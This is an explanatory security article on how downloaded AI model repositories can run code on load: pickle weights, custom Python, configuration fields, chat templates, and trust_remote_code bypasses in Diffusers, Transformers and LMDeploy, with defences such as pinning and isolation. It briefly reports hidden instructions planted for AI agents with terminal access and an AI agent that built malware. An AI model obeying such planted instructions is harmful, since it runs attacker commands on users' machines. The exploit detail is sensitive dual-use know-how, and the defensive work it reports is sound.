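# Refusing AI models that need unreviewed code, and isolating model conversion from production systems

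## How loading a model can run someone else's code

An AI model that anyone can download is a folder of files called a model repository. The publisher uploads it to a hosting site, and other people download it and run the model on their own machines. The best-known site is Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that it hosted 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026.

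Parts of a model repository can run as code during a routine load. For this reason, researchers at the security firm Zafran Labs warn in The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) against the common habit of thinking of these downloads as data, like photographs or spreadsheets. This can happen in three ways. The repository may include Python files that must run before the model works, its weight file may hold instructions as well as numbers, or a library may interpret a setting or template from the repository in a way that lets the publisher choose what runs.

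### What a model repository contains

Most of the data in a repository is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training produced. Weights are useless without an architecture, the sequence of calculations that applies them to an input. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the guide to version 5.17.0 of its Transformers library, calls the architecture the model's skeleton and a particular set of weights a checkpoint. A configuration file records the architecture's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Tokenizer files hold the rules for splitting text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input.

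When a user loads a model, Transformers reads the configuration, picks the matching architecture from its own code, builds it with random weights, and then replaces them with the publisher's weights. In this ordinary case the repository supplies only data, and all the code comes from a library the user has already installed.

### Custom model code

A configuration file could fully describe early neural networks because they used standard layers. Recent language models often come with their own attention mechanisms (the calculations that relate each word to the others), ways of encoding word order, or preprocessing, as Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Settings can't express a calculation that the library does not yet implement, so publishers ship Python files with the weights, usually for the innocent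 reason that every user would otherwise have to write the architecture again by hand. DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese model, has a Python configuration file of this kind in its repository. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom model code across five hosting sites.

A model's configuration file can point to Python files in its repository instead of to a class in the Transformers library. Transformers then downloads and imports those files, and importing a Python file executes it. Harmful code can therefore be anywhere in the file, and it runs before the library reads any weights. Hugging Face's libraries do this only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Once it is on, the publisher's Python has the same rights on the machine as any other program the user starts. A safe weight format doesn't prevent this, because the code runs regardless of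 the weights, even if there are none.

### Weight files that contain instructions

Saving a model turns objects in a program's memory into a file, and loading it turns the file back into objects, a step called deserialisation. Python's general tool for both is pickle, which PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to build models, long used for its weight files. In September 2025, Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* still described the use of pickle by major machine-learning frameworks as pervasive.

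A pickle file is a small program whose instructions Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Janus, Bonner and Wickens, in *Malice in Chains*, count about 70 kinds of instruction, four of which can lead to code execution. As Python runs the program, it keeps a stack of values that instructions add to or take from. One instruction imports a function by name and puts it on the stack, and others put an argument on top of it. Another instruction, REDUCE, takes both off, calls the function with the argument and puts the result on the stack.

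Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates the problem with a harmless example. It saves a short sentence in a pickle file and adds instructions that make Python print a line of text. A second program, written only to retrieve the sentence, loads the file. Python prints the extra line, and the program then receives the sentence intact. The second program contains no code to print that line, and its result shows no sign that other code ran. If the added instructions had copied a password file instead, the load would have looked just as normal.

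Blocking all function calls would not work, because harmless files need them too. The inspection output that Janus and colleagues show for a PyTorch model includes calls that rebuild its tensors, the grids of numbers that hold its weights. A pickle file can only refer to functions that already exist on the machine, but this protects very little, since some of Python's built-in functions run text as code. Python also doesn't check the file before acting on it. A researcher at the security firm ReversingLabs told CyberScoop that pickle loading works like an interpreter, acting on each instruction as it reads it.

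PyTorch has since narrowed this route. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that PyTorch now loads only weights by default and, when a user enables pickle loading, calls only functions on a predefined allowlist. The weights-only default applies from version 2.6. Older installations remain exposed, as do programs that load pickle files by other means, such as those that use the format for scikit-learn models.

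Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed to replace pickle for weights, has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so a publisher cannot put such a request in the file. Docs.rs' *safetensors 0.6.2* describes a file that begins with 8 bytes giving the length of the header as a whole number. The header comes next, written in JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values. It lists each tensor's number type, its shape and the positions where its values begin and end. The rest of the file is raw numbers. For a model with two tensors of 1,024 by 1,024 values at 4 bytes each, the header places the first at bytes 0 to 4,194,304 of the data and the second from there to 8,388,608. Loading software looks up these positions and copies the bytes.

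An attacker could abuse the length field, because 8 bytes can declare a header far larger than any computer's memory. The library therefore refuses headers above 100 MB, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the project's page since Hugging Face gave the format to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. The page also says that loading a safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code. That is true of the format, but the guarantee covers only the weights, and some library has to read the rest of the model.

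### Configuration fields and chat templates

A configuration file is plain text, and Hugging Face's core libraries handle it safely because they accept simple values and pass them to a fixed set of classes. Unit 42 found three other libraries that did not: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and a Swiss university. All three passed settings from the model to Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that builds Python objects when given the name of what to build and the arguments to use. The developers evidently expected the name of a class from their own library. But Hydra accepted the name of any function, including built-in ones that run text as code, so whoever wrote the configuration could choose what code ran.

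Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files, so a user could follow the standard advice on weight formats and still be exposed. A hostile repository would not need to include a Python file, because the vulnerable code was in the library on the user's machine. All three publishers have added allowlists of what a configuration may name: FlexTok in June 2025, Uni2TS on 31 July 2025 and NeMo in version 2.3.2. Unit 42 had found no attacks through these flaws as of December 2025. It also counted more than a hundred Python libraries behind models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. This doesn't prove that the other libraries are vulnerable, but it shows that loading a model safely depends on a lot of code as well as the file format.

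Chat templates raise a similar problem. A chat model expects a conversation as one long text with markers between the speakers, and a chat template defines how to produce that text. GGUF is a format for running models locally. According to the ggml project's specification (version 0.9.7), a GGUF file contains the weights and all the other information needed to load the model, stored as named metadata. One optional field holds a chat template in Jinja, a templating language with loops, conditions and expressions. Software has to evaluate those expressions to produce the text. If it does so without restrictions, an expression can access Python and run commands.

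SGLang, a program for serving language models to many users, had this flaw in 2026. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, reported in April that SGLang's function for ranking documents evaluated the template from the model file in an unrestricted Jinja environment. The template's code ran when a request reached the ranking function, perhaps long after the operator had loaded the model and stopped watching. CERT/CC recommended Jinja's sandboxed environment, which blocks access to Python's internals. Developers merged that change on 29 April 2026, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* gives 0.5.11 as the first fixed version. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) records the same kind of flaw in llama-cpp-python, another program that loads GGUF files.

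A chat template can also do harm without any software flaw. iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes GGUF files on Hugging Face with a Windows trojan appended after the weights, in a part of the file that programs running the model do not read. The attackers altered the chat template so that the model began every answer with a command to extract and start the trojan. Loading the model and chatting with it did not infect the computer; the user had to run the command. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions for AI agents with terminal access, which could follow them without human involvement. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total.

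A fake model from November 2026 used all of these routes at once, which shows how they compare in practice. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the analysis by the security company JFrog. The configuration pointed to hostile Python files, two pickle files held the same code, and the chat template tried to break out of Jinja's sandbox. PyTorch's default settings since version 2.6 stop the pickle files. Transformers' sandbox stops the template, but servers that use plain Jinja have no such protection. The Python files run for anyone who has turned on the remote-code setting. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

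### Why people convert models

Conversion means reading a model in one format and writing it in another. People convert pickle files to safetensors for safety, because the copy has no instructions left in it, and for speed, because a program can map the weights from disk straight into memory and load single tensors on demand. They convert to GGUF because programs that run models locally need it and because one file is easier to share than a folder. They often quantise the model at the same time, storing each weight with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take 14 GB at 16 bits each and about 3.5 GB at 4 bits, so quantising can make a model small enough to fit on a laptop.

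A conversion job has to open the original file. If that is a pickle file and the job reads it without restrictions, any hostile instructions in it run on the machine that was meant to make the file safe. Janus and colleagues pointed to Hugging Face's public conversion service as a target for this reason. The output also needs some care, because a GGUF file has no pickle instructions but may well contain a chat template.

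### Who might attack, and what their code can reach

Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways for hostile code to arrive. The easiest is to copy a good model, change its Python files and upload the result as an improved version. Independent developers constantly publish altered and quantised variants of popular models, so an unknown account name doesn't make users suspicious. An attacker can also take over the account of a trusted publisher, whose download counts and verified badges make the harmful upload look trustworthy. The third way is to alter a copy after it leaves the original repository, at a mirror or proxy or in the cache, the local folder where downloaded models are kept for reuse. A poisoned cache is hard to notice because the original repository remains clean and the harmful copy loads again without any network traffic.

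Unit 42 describes another variant that requires no stolen password. When a publisher deletes an account or moves its models elsewhere, someone else may be able to register the old name and recreate the old path. Any system that fetches the model by name alone then gets whatever the new owner put there. Siddiq and colleagues point out that honest publishers also sometimes ship insecure code through carelessness, which others can exploit later.

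The scan that Faisal reports covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, among others, and found the five malicious ones, or about one for every 45,000 with GGUF files. That rate is low, but a scan misses attacks it can't detect and repositories that are no longer online. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories from JFrog's case two days earlier, for example. The stronger reason for an organisation to be concerned is how much an attacker could gain from a single successful attack.

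Code that arrives by any of these routes runs with the rights of the user or service that loaded the model. It does not need an administrator's password, because an ordinary account on a machine used for AI work can already read a great deal. JFrog's example targeted environment variables, the named settings that programs receive at start-up, where developers often keep passwords and cloud keys. It also looked for a Kubernetes token, the credential a program uses to identify itself to the system that manages a cluster of machines. It sent what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a site that a server for loading models would normally contact. JFrog knew of no outside victim, but the AI agent that built the model had tested it on its own machine and so published its own OpenAI key and database password.

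An intruder can use stolen keys and tokens to get into other machines. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset in its data-processing pipeline. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the intruder gained control of a node, collected service credentials and moved across internal clusters over a weekend.

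### Two defences

An organisation can defend itself by refusing to load any model that needs unreviewed code, whether that code is in Python files or in a pickle, and by enforcing this before anything opens the files. This works well against custom model code, which is visible from the list of files and the configuration. It works less well against flaws like those in NeMo or SGLang, where the repository looked like plain data and the weakness was in software the organisation had chosen itself.

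The other defence is to open dangerous files only on a machine or in a container that holds no credentials, cannot reach production systems and can send almost nothing out. Hugging Face recommends both defences, telling users to keep pickle files out of production and to test models in non-production environments first. Isolation works even when nobody knew about the flaw in advance. Its weak point is the output file, which someone will want to move into production.

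## How the remote-code setting works and how it has failed

The remote-code setting is the protection most people have in mind when they call a downloaded model safe to load. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, a security company's account of one flaw in the setting, notes that organisations write policies around it and that scanners search source code for places where a developer has turned it on. The setting is narrower than those policies imply, because it is an option that a program passes to one family of libraries, and each library must check it at every point where it might run a publisher's Python. In 2026 researchers found several points where a library skipped the check or made it too early.

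### What happens during a load

A program loads a model by calling the function from_pretrained with the name of a model repository. Hugging Face stores repositories with git, which records each saved version as a commit labeled with a 40-character hash. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, the reference page for the loading functions, lists "main" as the default version, which means whatever the publisher uploaded most recently. It lists the remote-code setting as off by default and tells users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read.

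In the Transformers source code that Hugging Face published in July 2026, the function downloads the configuration file first. According to a comment in the code, this gets the commit hash as early as possible. Later requests can then use that hash to fetch the same version, even if the publisher has since uploaded a new one.

The function then looks for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies another model. If the repository holds one and the user has installed PEFT, the library that handles adapters, the function switches to the base model named in the adapter's configuration. The remaining steps apply to the base model's repository, which the user may never have heard of.

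Next the function checks whether the configuration names any custom classes. A class is a block of Python that defines a kind of object, in this case a kind of model. Publishers list theirs in a field called auto_map. Hugging Face's *Customizing models*, the guide to version 5.11.0, shows that each entry pairs a role, such as the configuration or the model, with the class that should fill it. An entry can begin with the name of another repository, and the Python then comes from there. The function also checks whether Transformers has its own class for this type of model. What it does with a repository that names custom code depends on that answer and on the setting:

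| Remote-code setting | Transformers has its own class | Transformers has no class |
|---|---|---|
| On | Runs the publisher's code | Runs the publisher's code |
| Off | Uses its own class | Stops with an error |
| Not given | Uses its own class | Asks the user, then stops if there is no answer |

With the setting on, the publisher's code runs even if Transformers could load the model without it, unless the user has registered their own class for that model type. Someone who turns the setting on out of habit, for a model that doesn't need it, loses the protection without gaining anything.

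Leaving the setting out is slightly different from turning it off, although the documentation gives off as the default. If the setting is missing, Hugging Face's code (July 2026) prints a message saying that the repository contains custom code, asks the user whether to run it, and waits 15 seconds. Pressing Enter counts as no, and if nobody answers, the load fails with an error. On an unattended server the result is the same as off, but a hurried developer at a terminal can type one letter and run the code. Passing an explicit "False" prevents the prompt.

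If the answer is yes, the library downloads the Python file, reads it to find which packages it needs, and checks that the machine has them. It copies the file, and any neighbouring files it refers to, into a cache folder whose path includes the commit hash. It then imports the copy, which runs the publisher's code before the library has checked that the file contains the class named in the configuration.

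When a load brings in new code files and the user hasn't requested a particular version, the library prints a warning to check them for malicious additions, then imports them without pausing. Hugging Face's guide to version 5.17.0 recommends requesting custom models by commit hash, because the code may have changed since the user last looked. That hash does not cover code from a second repository, which has its own version option, `code_revision`. This option also defaults to "main", so a user who fixes the model's version can still receive new Python whenever the code's author uploads some.

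### When the check and the load are in different places

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It had more than 8.1 million downloads in July 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). That month, Zaban and Shani (2026) of Zafran Labs described in *FaceHugger* three vulnerabilities that let a repository run code on a machine where the remote-code setting was off. Each has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and a severity score out of 10.

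A Diffusers repository usually holds several components, such as one that processes the prompt and one that turns numbers into pixels, which a pipeline runs in order. Most pipelines come with the library, but a repository can supply its own in a Python file. Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers loaded a pipeline in two stages. First, a download function read the configuration to determine whether the repository contained a custom pipeline, and stopped if it found one while the remote-code setting was off. A later stage read the configuration again from the local copy, separately determined which file held the pipeline, and imported that file without checking the setting. If the first stage missed custom code that the second stage found, the code ran even with the setting off.

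In CVE-2026-44827 (severity 8.8), the download function and the later stage handled a missing value differently. Users normally don't name a custom pipeline, and Python prints the missing name as None. The later stage built a file name from this value without checking whether it was empty, so it looked for a file called None.py and treated it as the pipeline. The download function did not look for that file. A repository containing None.py needed no change to its configuration, and the researchers got one to return a fully working pipeline, so the user would have seen nothing wrong. Anyone checking old downloads can look for None.py.

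In CVE-2026-45804 (severity 7.5), the download function fetched the configuration, checked it, and then fetched the rest of the repository in a second request. Unless the user had asked for a specific version, each request fetched the latest one. A publisher could therefore pass the check with a harmless configuration, then replace it with a harmful one before the second request, and the harmful one would be loaded. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) classifies the flaw as time-of-check to time-of-use, the standard category for such errors.

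Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds in local tests. That is too short to catch a chosen victim, but they argue that an attacker with a popular repository could succeed by chance. If 10,000 people a day download a repository for the first time, spread evenly over the day, a download starts every 8.6 seconds, and a change at a random moment has about a 3.5% chance of falling in someone's gap. The attacker would need about 29 changes, on average, to catch one victim. People who already have all the files in their cache are safe, because the function returns before it makes the second request.

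CVE-2026-44513 (severity 8.8) covers three ways around the check, all reported by the GitHub user Vancir. In the first, the user loads a model from one repository and asks for a pipeline from another. The download function looked for the pipeline in the first repository's file list, did not find it, and treated the request as having no custom code. The other two involve models already saved on the user's own disk. Loading from a local folder skipped the download function, and the check with it, so a pipeline requested from Hugging Face ran unchecked. Custom component files in the folder also ran unchecked, even if the user passed no unusual option.

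The local routes matter most to careful organisations, which may download a model once, store it internally and load it from there to avoid surprises from the internet. In Diffusers, this sensible practice removed the protection that a direct download would have had.

Version 0.38.0 closed all five routes by moving the check into the step that loads the Python file. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, six weeks after their report; Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May. The timing flaw's CVE entry appeared later, on 20 May according to Zaban and Shani and on 15 July according to OSV's record.

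The Hacker News reports that the maintainers advise users who cannot upgrade to load only from audited sources, read the pipeline file in any second repository, and search local folders, including component subfolders, for unexpected Python files. An audit offers little protection against the timing flaw, since the harmful version may exist only briefly. Requesting a specific commit prevents this, because both requests then fetch the same version.

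Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers that affects only people who have turned the setting on. Transformers records the commit hash when it fetches the configuration, but some loading paths do not pass the hash to the function that downloads the Python file. That function then looks up the latest version again. A user can therefore review a repository's code, decide to trust it, and then run a newer file that was added moments earlier. In Hugging Face's source code from July 2026, the download call still omits the hash. The call does include any version the user has requested, so a user who asks for a specific commit gets the matching code, as long as that code is in the same repository.

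The library prints its warning about new files in this case too, but people who have used a publisher's model for months are unlikely to read the code again. If they look later, they may find nothing, because a publisher can remove a commit from the repository's history. The copy in the user's cache, in a folder named after the hash, may then be the best evidence of what ran. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw, but Zaban and Shani's account doesn't name a version that fixes it.

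### When a configuration field reaches another loader

The Diffusers flaws were errors in an existing check. In CVE-2026-4372, which Pluto Security found in Transformers, the publisher's code came in through a part of the library that did not check the setting.

The flaw came from three design decisions. First, when Transformers read a configuration file, it set the fields it knew, such as the vocabulary size, and then copied every other field onto the configuration object, including those whose names begin with an underscore, which Python programmers use to mark values as internal. Second, one of these internal values selects the program that calculates the model's attention, since several programs can do the same calculation at different speeds. Third, in version 4.50.0, from March 2025, Hugging Face let users fetch such programs, called kernels, from its site. If the internal value looked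 like the name of a repository (an owner, a slash and a name), the library downloaded the Python package at that address and imported it.

A model's configuration file could therefore name a repository of the attacker's choice, and an ordinary load would run that repository's code even with the setting off. The model repository itself contained no Python, so searching it for code files would not have revealed the attack. The developers had anticipated part of the danger. Transformers deleted the internal field when it saved a configuration. When it loaded one, it replaced the public version of the field with the caller's value but did not filter the internal field.

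According to Pluto Security, the flaw was exploitable from version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025, through the 5.2 series, and version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security based its narrower range on the code's history, since the loading path used in the exploit did not exist before 4.56.0. Organisations that follow the OSV record will replace some installations that were never exposed, which does no harm.

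The flaw also required an optional package called kernels, which makes the number of people at risk hard to judge. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions of Transformers during the 27 weeks before the fix. Over the same period, people downloaded kernels about 1.7 million times. Neither figure is a count of machines, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and one container image (a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs) can start on thousands of machines without a new download. Still, the kernels figure is the better guide to exposure, and the 232 million figure greatly overstates it.

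Pluto Security argues that the extra requirement concentrated the risk rather than reducing it. The kernels package comes with the full installation of Transformers and with Hugging Face's reference container images, and people install it to speed up models on GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. These machines often hold cloud credentials and valuable models, so a company with GPU servers has good reason to take the flaw seriously. Pluto Security also says that every GPU-accelerated set-up has the package by default, but this is hard to reconcile with its own count. Weekly downloads of kernels did grow ninefold over the period, from about 30,000 to 270,000, so the flaw would have reached more people each month it stayed open.

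After the fix, Transformers no longer copies two named internal fields from a configuration file, and it requires the remote-code setting before it loads a kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernels-community organisation. Pluto Security criticises the first change because it is a denylist, which protects only against the fields its writers thought to list. An allowlist of permitted fields would be safer, but custom models need to add their own fields. The second change is the stronger protection because it applies to the kernel loader regardless of how the loader received the repository name.

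Hugging Face released the fix ten days after Pluto Security's report, even though an automated system at the bug-reporting site huntr had wrongly closed the report as a duplicate. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line about kernels, without explaining it or giving its severity. The CVE entry, which rated the severity at 7.8, appeared 81 days after the fix. Almost three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of downloads, or 7 to 8 million a week.

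Another Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-5241, affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images and loads a second model inside it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* explains that data from the publisher's configuration file could override the remote-code setting for the inner model, even when the user had explicitly turned it off. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* lists all versions before 5.5.0 as affected.

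### When code reaches the disk before consent

A model repository can include its own text-generation routine in a Python file, known in Transformers as custom_generate code. On 1 September 2026, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#456290, about how the library handled these files. Transformers downloaded the file and copied it to the module cache before checking the remote-code setting. The code still did not run without the user's consent, but the file stayed on the disk even if the user refused.

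When first published, CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reported that there was no fix and listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected. Hugging Face released a fix in version 5.17.0 on 9 September, and CERT/CC corrected the affected range to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 on 24 September. A user with version 5.10 who relied on the original note would have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

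Hugging Face explained the range in a statement that CERT/CC published with the revision. Versions 4.52 to 4.56.2 made the check before the download, and version 4.57.0 reversed the order by mistake. In the 4.57 series, ordinary loading of a repository with such a file wrote the file to disk. From version 5.0.0, this happened only if the user also asked for the custom routine.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) gives a severity of 7.8, which assumes complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Hugging Face proposes 4.3, arguing that a score like 7.8 describes code execution, which the setting still prevented. CERT/CC also warns in its note that on systems that reuse cache paths, a later load of a trusted model might pick up the attacker's file. Hugging Face rejects this too, saying that two repositories cannot share a path because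 each cached file's path includes the source repository's name and commit hash. In its source code, the function that copies the files does build the path this way.

The evidence so far supports the lower score, since the known harm was an unwanted file. Still, refusing the code leaves behind a file that users don't expect. A security team that finds hostile Python in a cache folder has to work out whether it ran, and any other program that runs files from that folder could run it despite the user's refusal. Hugging Face says that users can safely delete the module cache, because the library rebuilds it when needed and the weights are stored elsewhere.

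The same feature had an earlier and more serious fault. Hugging Face's *Require trust_remote_code to run a local-directory custom_generate* records a June 2026 change to how Transformers handled generation code in a local folder. The library had treated any folder on the user's disk as trusted, so a user who pointed it to a downloaded model's generation routine ran that code even with the setting off. The same assumption caused the local-folder flaws in Diffusers. Hugging Face's *Release v5.12.0* lists the change as a fix.

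### When a tool turns the setting on

Most organisations use Transformers through a program that compresses models or serves them to users, and that program chooses the value of the setting.

LMDeploy, a toolkit for compressing and serving language models, always turned the remote-code setting on. GitHub's *lmdeploy* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-46517, reports that the value was hard-coded in the function that identifies a model's architecture, which every load goes through, and in the functions for quantising models. Users had no warning and no option to change it. Starting the server with a model's name ran the publisher's Python, even if the user had never heard of the setting or their company forbade it. OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) lists versions up to 0.12.3 as affected and 0.13.0 as the fixed version.

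According to the advisory, nobody could use this flaw to attack an LMDeploy server over the network, because the person running the server chooses the model, and exploiting it did not require compromising a trusted supplier. The reporter classifies it as a failure to be safe by default and rates its severity medium, though the database entry labels it high. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026), a second advisory on the same hard-coded value, describes deployments where the model's location comes from a configuration that other people can edit. Anyone who can change that location can then run code on the server.

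The advisory compares LMDeploy with other language-model servers. Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference and the widely used vLLM both leave the setting off unless the operator passes an option to turn it on. According to vLLM's code documentation, its function for loading a custom class requires the setting as an argument and checks it immediately before loading the class, so a developer who calls the function must decide whether to allow remote code.

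In the LMDeploy case, an organisation that searches its own code for the setting finds nothing, because the value is in a dependency. The only ways to discover it are to read the dependency's source or to load a harmless test model that reports when its code runs.

### What "off" guarantees

When the remote-code setting is explicitly off, current versions of Transformers do not import the Python files that a repository lists in auto_map. The library either uses its own class for the model or stops. Blocking these imports closes the easiest route for an attacker.

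The guarantee depends on the version. Fixing the flaws described here requires at least Transformers 5.17.0, Diffusers 0.38.0 and LMDeploy 0.13.0. These are minimums because Transformers alone needed four fixes to this protection between March and September 2026. Later releases have tightened other parts of the loading process. For example, version 5.22.2, from 6 November, hardened the sandbox for chat templates, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026).

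The setting also covers only code that checks it, so it does not cover the Hydra flaws in NeMo and other libraries, or pickle files that another program opens. PyTorch's equivalent protection for weight files has failed in a similar way. Pluto Security points to CVE-2025-32434, from April 2025, in which a crafted file could run code even when the user had told PyTorch to load only weights.

Where a library makes the check affects how often it fails. Diffusers, for example, can load from the internet or a local folder, with a standard or custom pipeline, and with components from one repository or two. If the check is at the start of loading, developers have to repeat it on every path, and they may leave it out when they add a feature. But every path that runs a publisher's Python must eventually import a file. A check at the import also covers features added later, and it examines the file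 that is about to run instead of an earlier description of it. This is why one change in Diffusers closed five routes, including three that Zaban and Shani had not found.

Transformers had not fully adopted this design by July 2026. The function that downloads and imports a custom class contained a note telling developers to call it for trusted repositories, but no check. The check was in the calling code, and the flaws in the generation feature arose where that code checked too late or assumed that a local folder was safe.

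A check at the point of import has to cover every importer, and the kernels package had its own importer. The check should also tie the user's consent to particular code, because a "yes" under the current setting applies to whatever the repository contains at load time. Transformers already fingerprints the Python files just before running them, to detect whether they have changed since the last load. Comparing that fingerprint with one a reviewer had approved would prevent the substitution that Zaban and Shani found in Transformers.

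Checks inside a library don't help when the program calling it has already allowed remote code, as LMDeploy did. Pluto Security therefore advises treating every model load as if it might run code, whatever the settings, and isolating it. The company had just found one way around the setting and expected others to follow, and three later fixes in Transformers support its advice.

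## Why custom model code is hard to review

Hugging Face's documentation tells users to turn on the remote-code setting only for repositories whose code they have read, but publishers of leading models ask people to turn it on. All the Transformers examples in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the Hugging Face page of a large Chinese model from 2026, turn it on. Anyone who follows both sets of instructions has to read the publisher's Python, often thousands of lines, before loading the model. The publisher can change that code afterwards.

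### What a review has to cover

A review should start with the configuration files, because they determine which Python files the library imports. The tokenizer has its own configuration, so a reviewer who checks only the model's can miss the tokenizer's code. *Free Hugs*, by the security company Checkmarx, demonstrates a repository with a valid model and a malicious tokenizer. Importing a file runs its code even if the class named in the configuration does not exist, so a reviewer has to read the whole file, including parts unrelated to that class.

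The reviewer next has to follow the imports. Some lead to other files in the same repository, and a configuration entry can point to a different repository, whose code needs the same review. Other imports refer to packages the user must install separately. Transformers checks only that these packages are present, so the reviewer has to confirm that each name belongs to the expected project and record the version.

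The program that loads the model also needs review. Checkmarx points out that Python treats the quoted word "False" as true, because any non-empty text counts as true. A program that reads the remote-code setting from a text file and passes it on without converting it to a Boolean may turn the setting on even though its operator wrote "False".

Custom model code can be thousands of lines long. DeepSeek-OCR-2, a model for reading text in images, has 4,527 lines of Python, counted from files that a developer copied unchanged from commit aaa02f38 into another project, in a commit called *Add DeepSeek-OCR-2 modeling files from HuggingFace hub (verbatim)*. The image encoder takes up 1,015 of those lines, a file of conversation formats 280 and the configuration class 210. At 300 lines an hour, one careful reading would take about 15 hours.

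Much of this code goes unused in a given model. One class in the image encoder contains eight alternative designs for a single component, and the configuration selects one. The reviewer must either read all eight or work out which one runs and check that no later configuration selects another. The reviewer also needs to know what ordinary neural-network code looks like, since almost every line is tensor arithmetic and a harmful line could be anywhere.

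Other models come with similar amounts of custom code. The earlier DeepSeek-OCR has a single modelling file of 1,993 lines, according to a mirror of DeepSeek's repository. A user's copy of *Kimi K2.7 Code*, another Moonshot AI model, has four Python files totalling about 162 kilobytes, roughly twice the size of the DeepSeek file.

Reviewers can save time because publishers reuse one another's code. A notice in *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a copy of an earlier Kimi model, lists two files of modelling code that Moonshot AI took from DeepSeek-V3. Converted copies also carry the original's code, such as the 1,922-line modelling file in mlx-community's *DeepSeek-V2.5-1210-4bit*. Someone who has already reviewed the original can compare the two versions with a program and read only the lines that differ. Matching file names don't show that the code is the same, because an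 attacker who alters a good model will keep its file names.

Teams can sometimes avoid reviewing a model's custom code by waiting for Transformers to add its own version. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 on 27 December 2024, and Transformers added its own version of the architecture 91 days later, on 28 March 2025, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3*. Organisations that waited could then load the model with the remote-code setting off. Not every model gets this support, and a team that wants a new model in its first week can't rely on it.

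### Why an approval expires

A reviewer approves particular files, but people tend to remember the approval as applying to a model's name. The *Commit History* of one small Hugging Face repository shows that its owner created a README file, edited it four times, and then changed the modelling code. Anyone who read the code before that last commit and loaded the model by name afterwards would have run a version they had never seen.

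Commit pinning solves this by requesting one exact version. Hugging Face's loading functions accept a branch name, a tag or a commit hash as the version, but only the hash always refers to the same files. A branch moves forward with each upload, and a repository's owner can move a tag to a different commit, even if its name, such as "v1.0", looks like a fixed version. Git calculates the hash from the content of the commit, so a changed file produces a new hash.

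Code from a second repository needs its own hash, so what a pin protects depends on which versions the user has fixed:

| What the user fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Weights, configuration and code |
| A branch or tag | The same, whenever the owner moves it |
| The model's commit hash (`revision`) | Code in a second repository, installed packages |
| The code's commit hash as well (`code_revision`) | Installed packages, anything the code downloads while running |

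Zaban and Shani found that Transformers can look up the latest code again unless the user explicitly supplies the commit hash. According to a 2026 answer from Hugging Face's forum, reposted on longform.social, the hash that the library records itself helps with consistency but doesn't lock every later download. The answer recommends `snapshot_download`, which fetches a whole repository at one commit. An organisation can then review that folder and load the model from it on a machine without internet access. If the configuration refers to code in a second repository, the load fails, which alerts the reviewer to the missing code.

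Custom code can also bypass a version pin. If a model's Python downloads another file when it starts, the pin covers the download instruction but not the file. Static analysis by Siddiq and colleagues of code on Hugging Face produced 3,803 warnings about unsafe downloads from the site, typically because the code didn't request a fixed version.

Pinning a model to a commit hash also has drawbacks. The hash changes even when the owner only corrects a spelling mistake in the README, so if reviewers approve only hashes, they have to make a new decision about identical code. Storing a fingerprint of every reviewed file, including the configuration files that select the code, lets them easily confirm that the code hasn't changed. Users who never move to a newer commit also miss the publisher's bug fixes, so someone has to read the differences from time to time and approve a newer version.

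### How common custom code is

In January 2026, Siddiq and colleagues published the largest study of custom model code. They began with 15 popular model-hosting sites and kept five that were public, let them collect information on every repository, and supported custom code through standard loading functions. The five were Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub.

On the first three, they counted a repository if it had the tag "custom_code" or contained a Python file with one of the names that loading libraries look for. They included everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

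| Site | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
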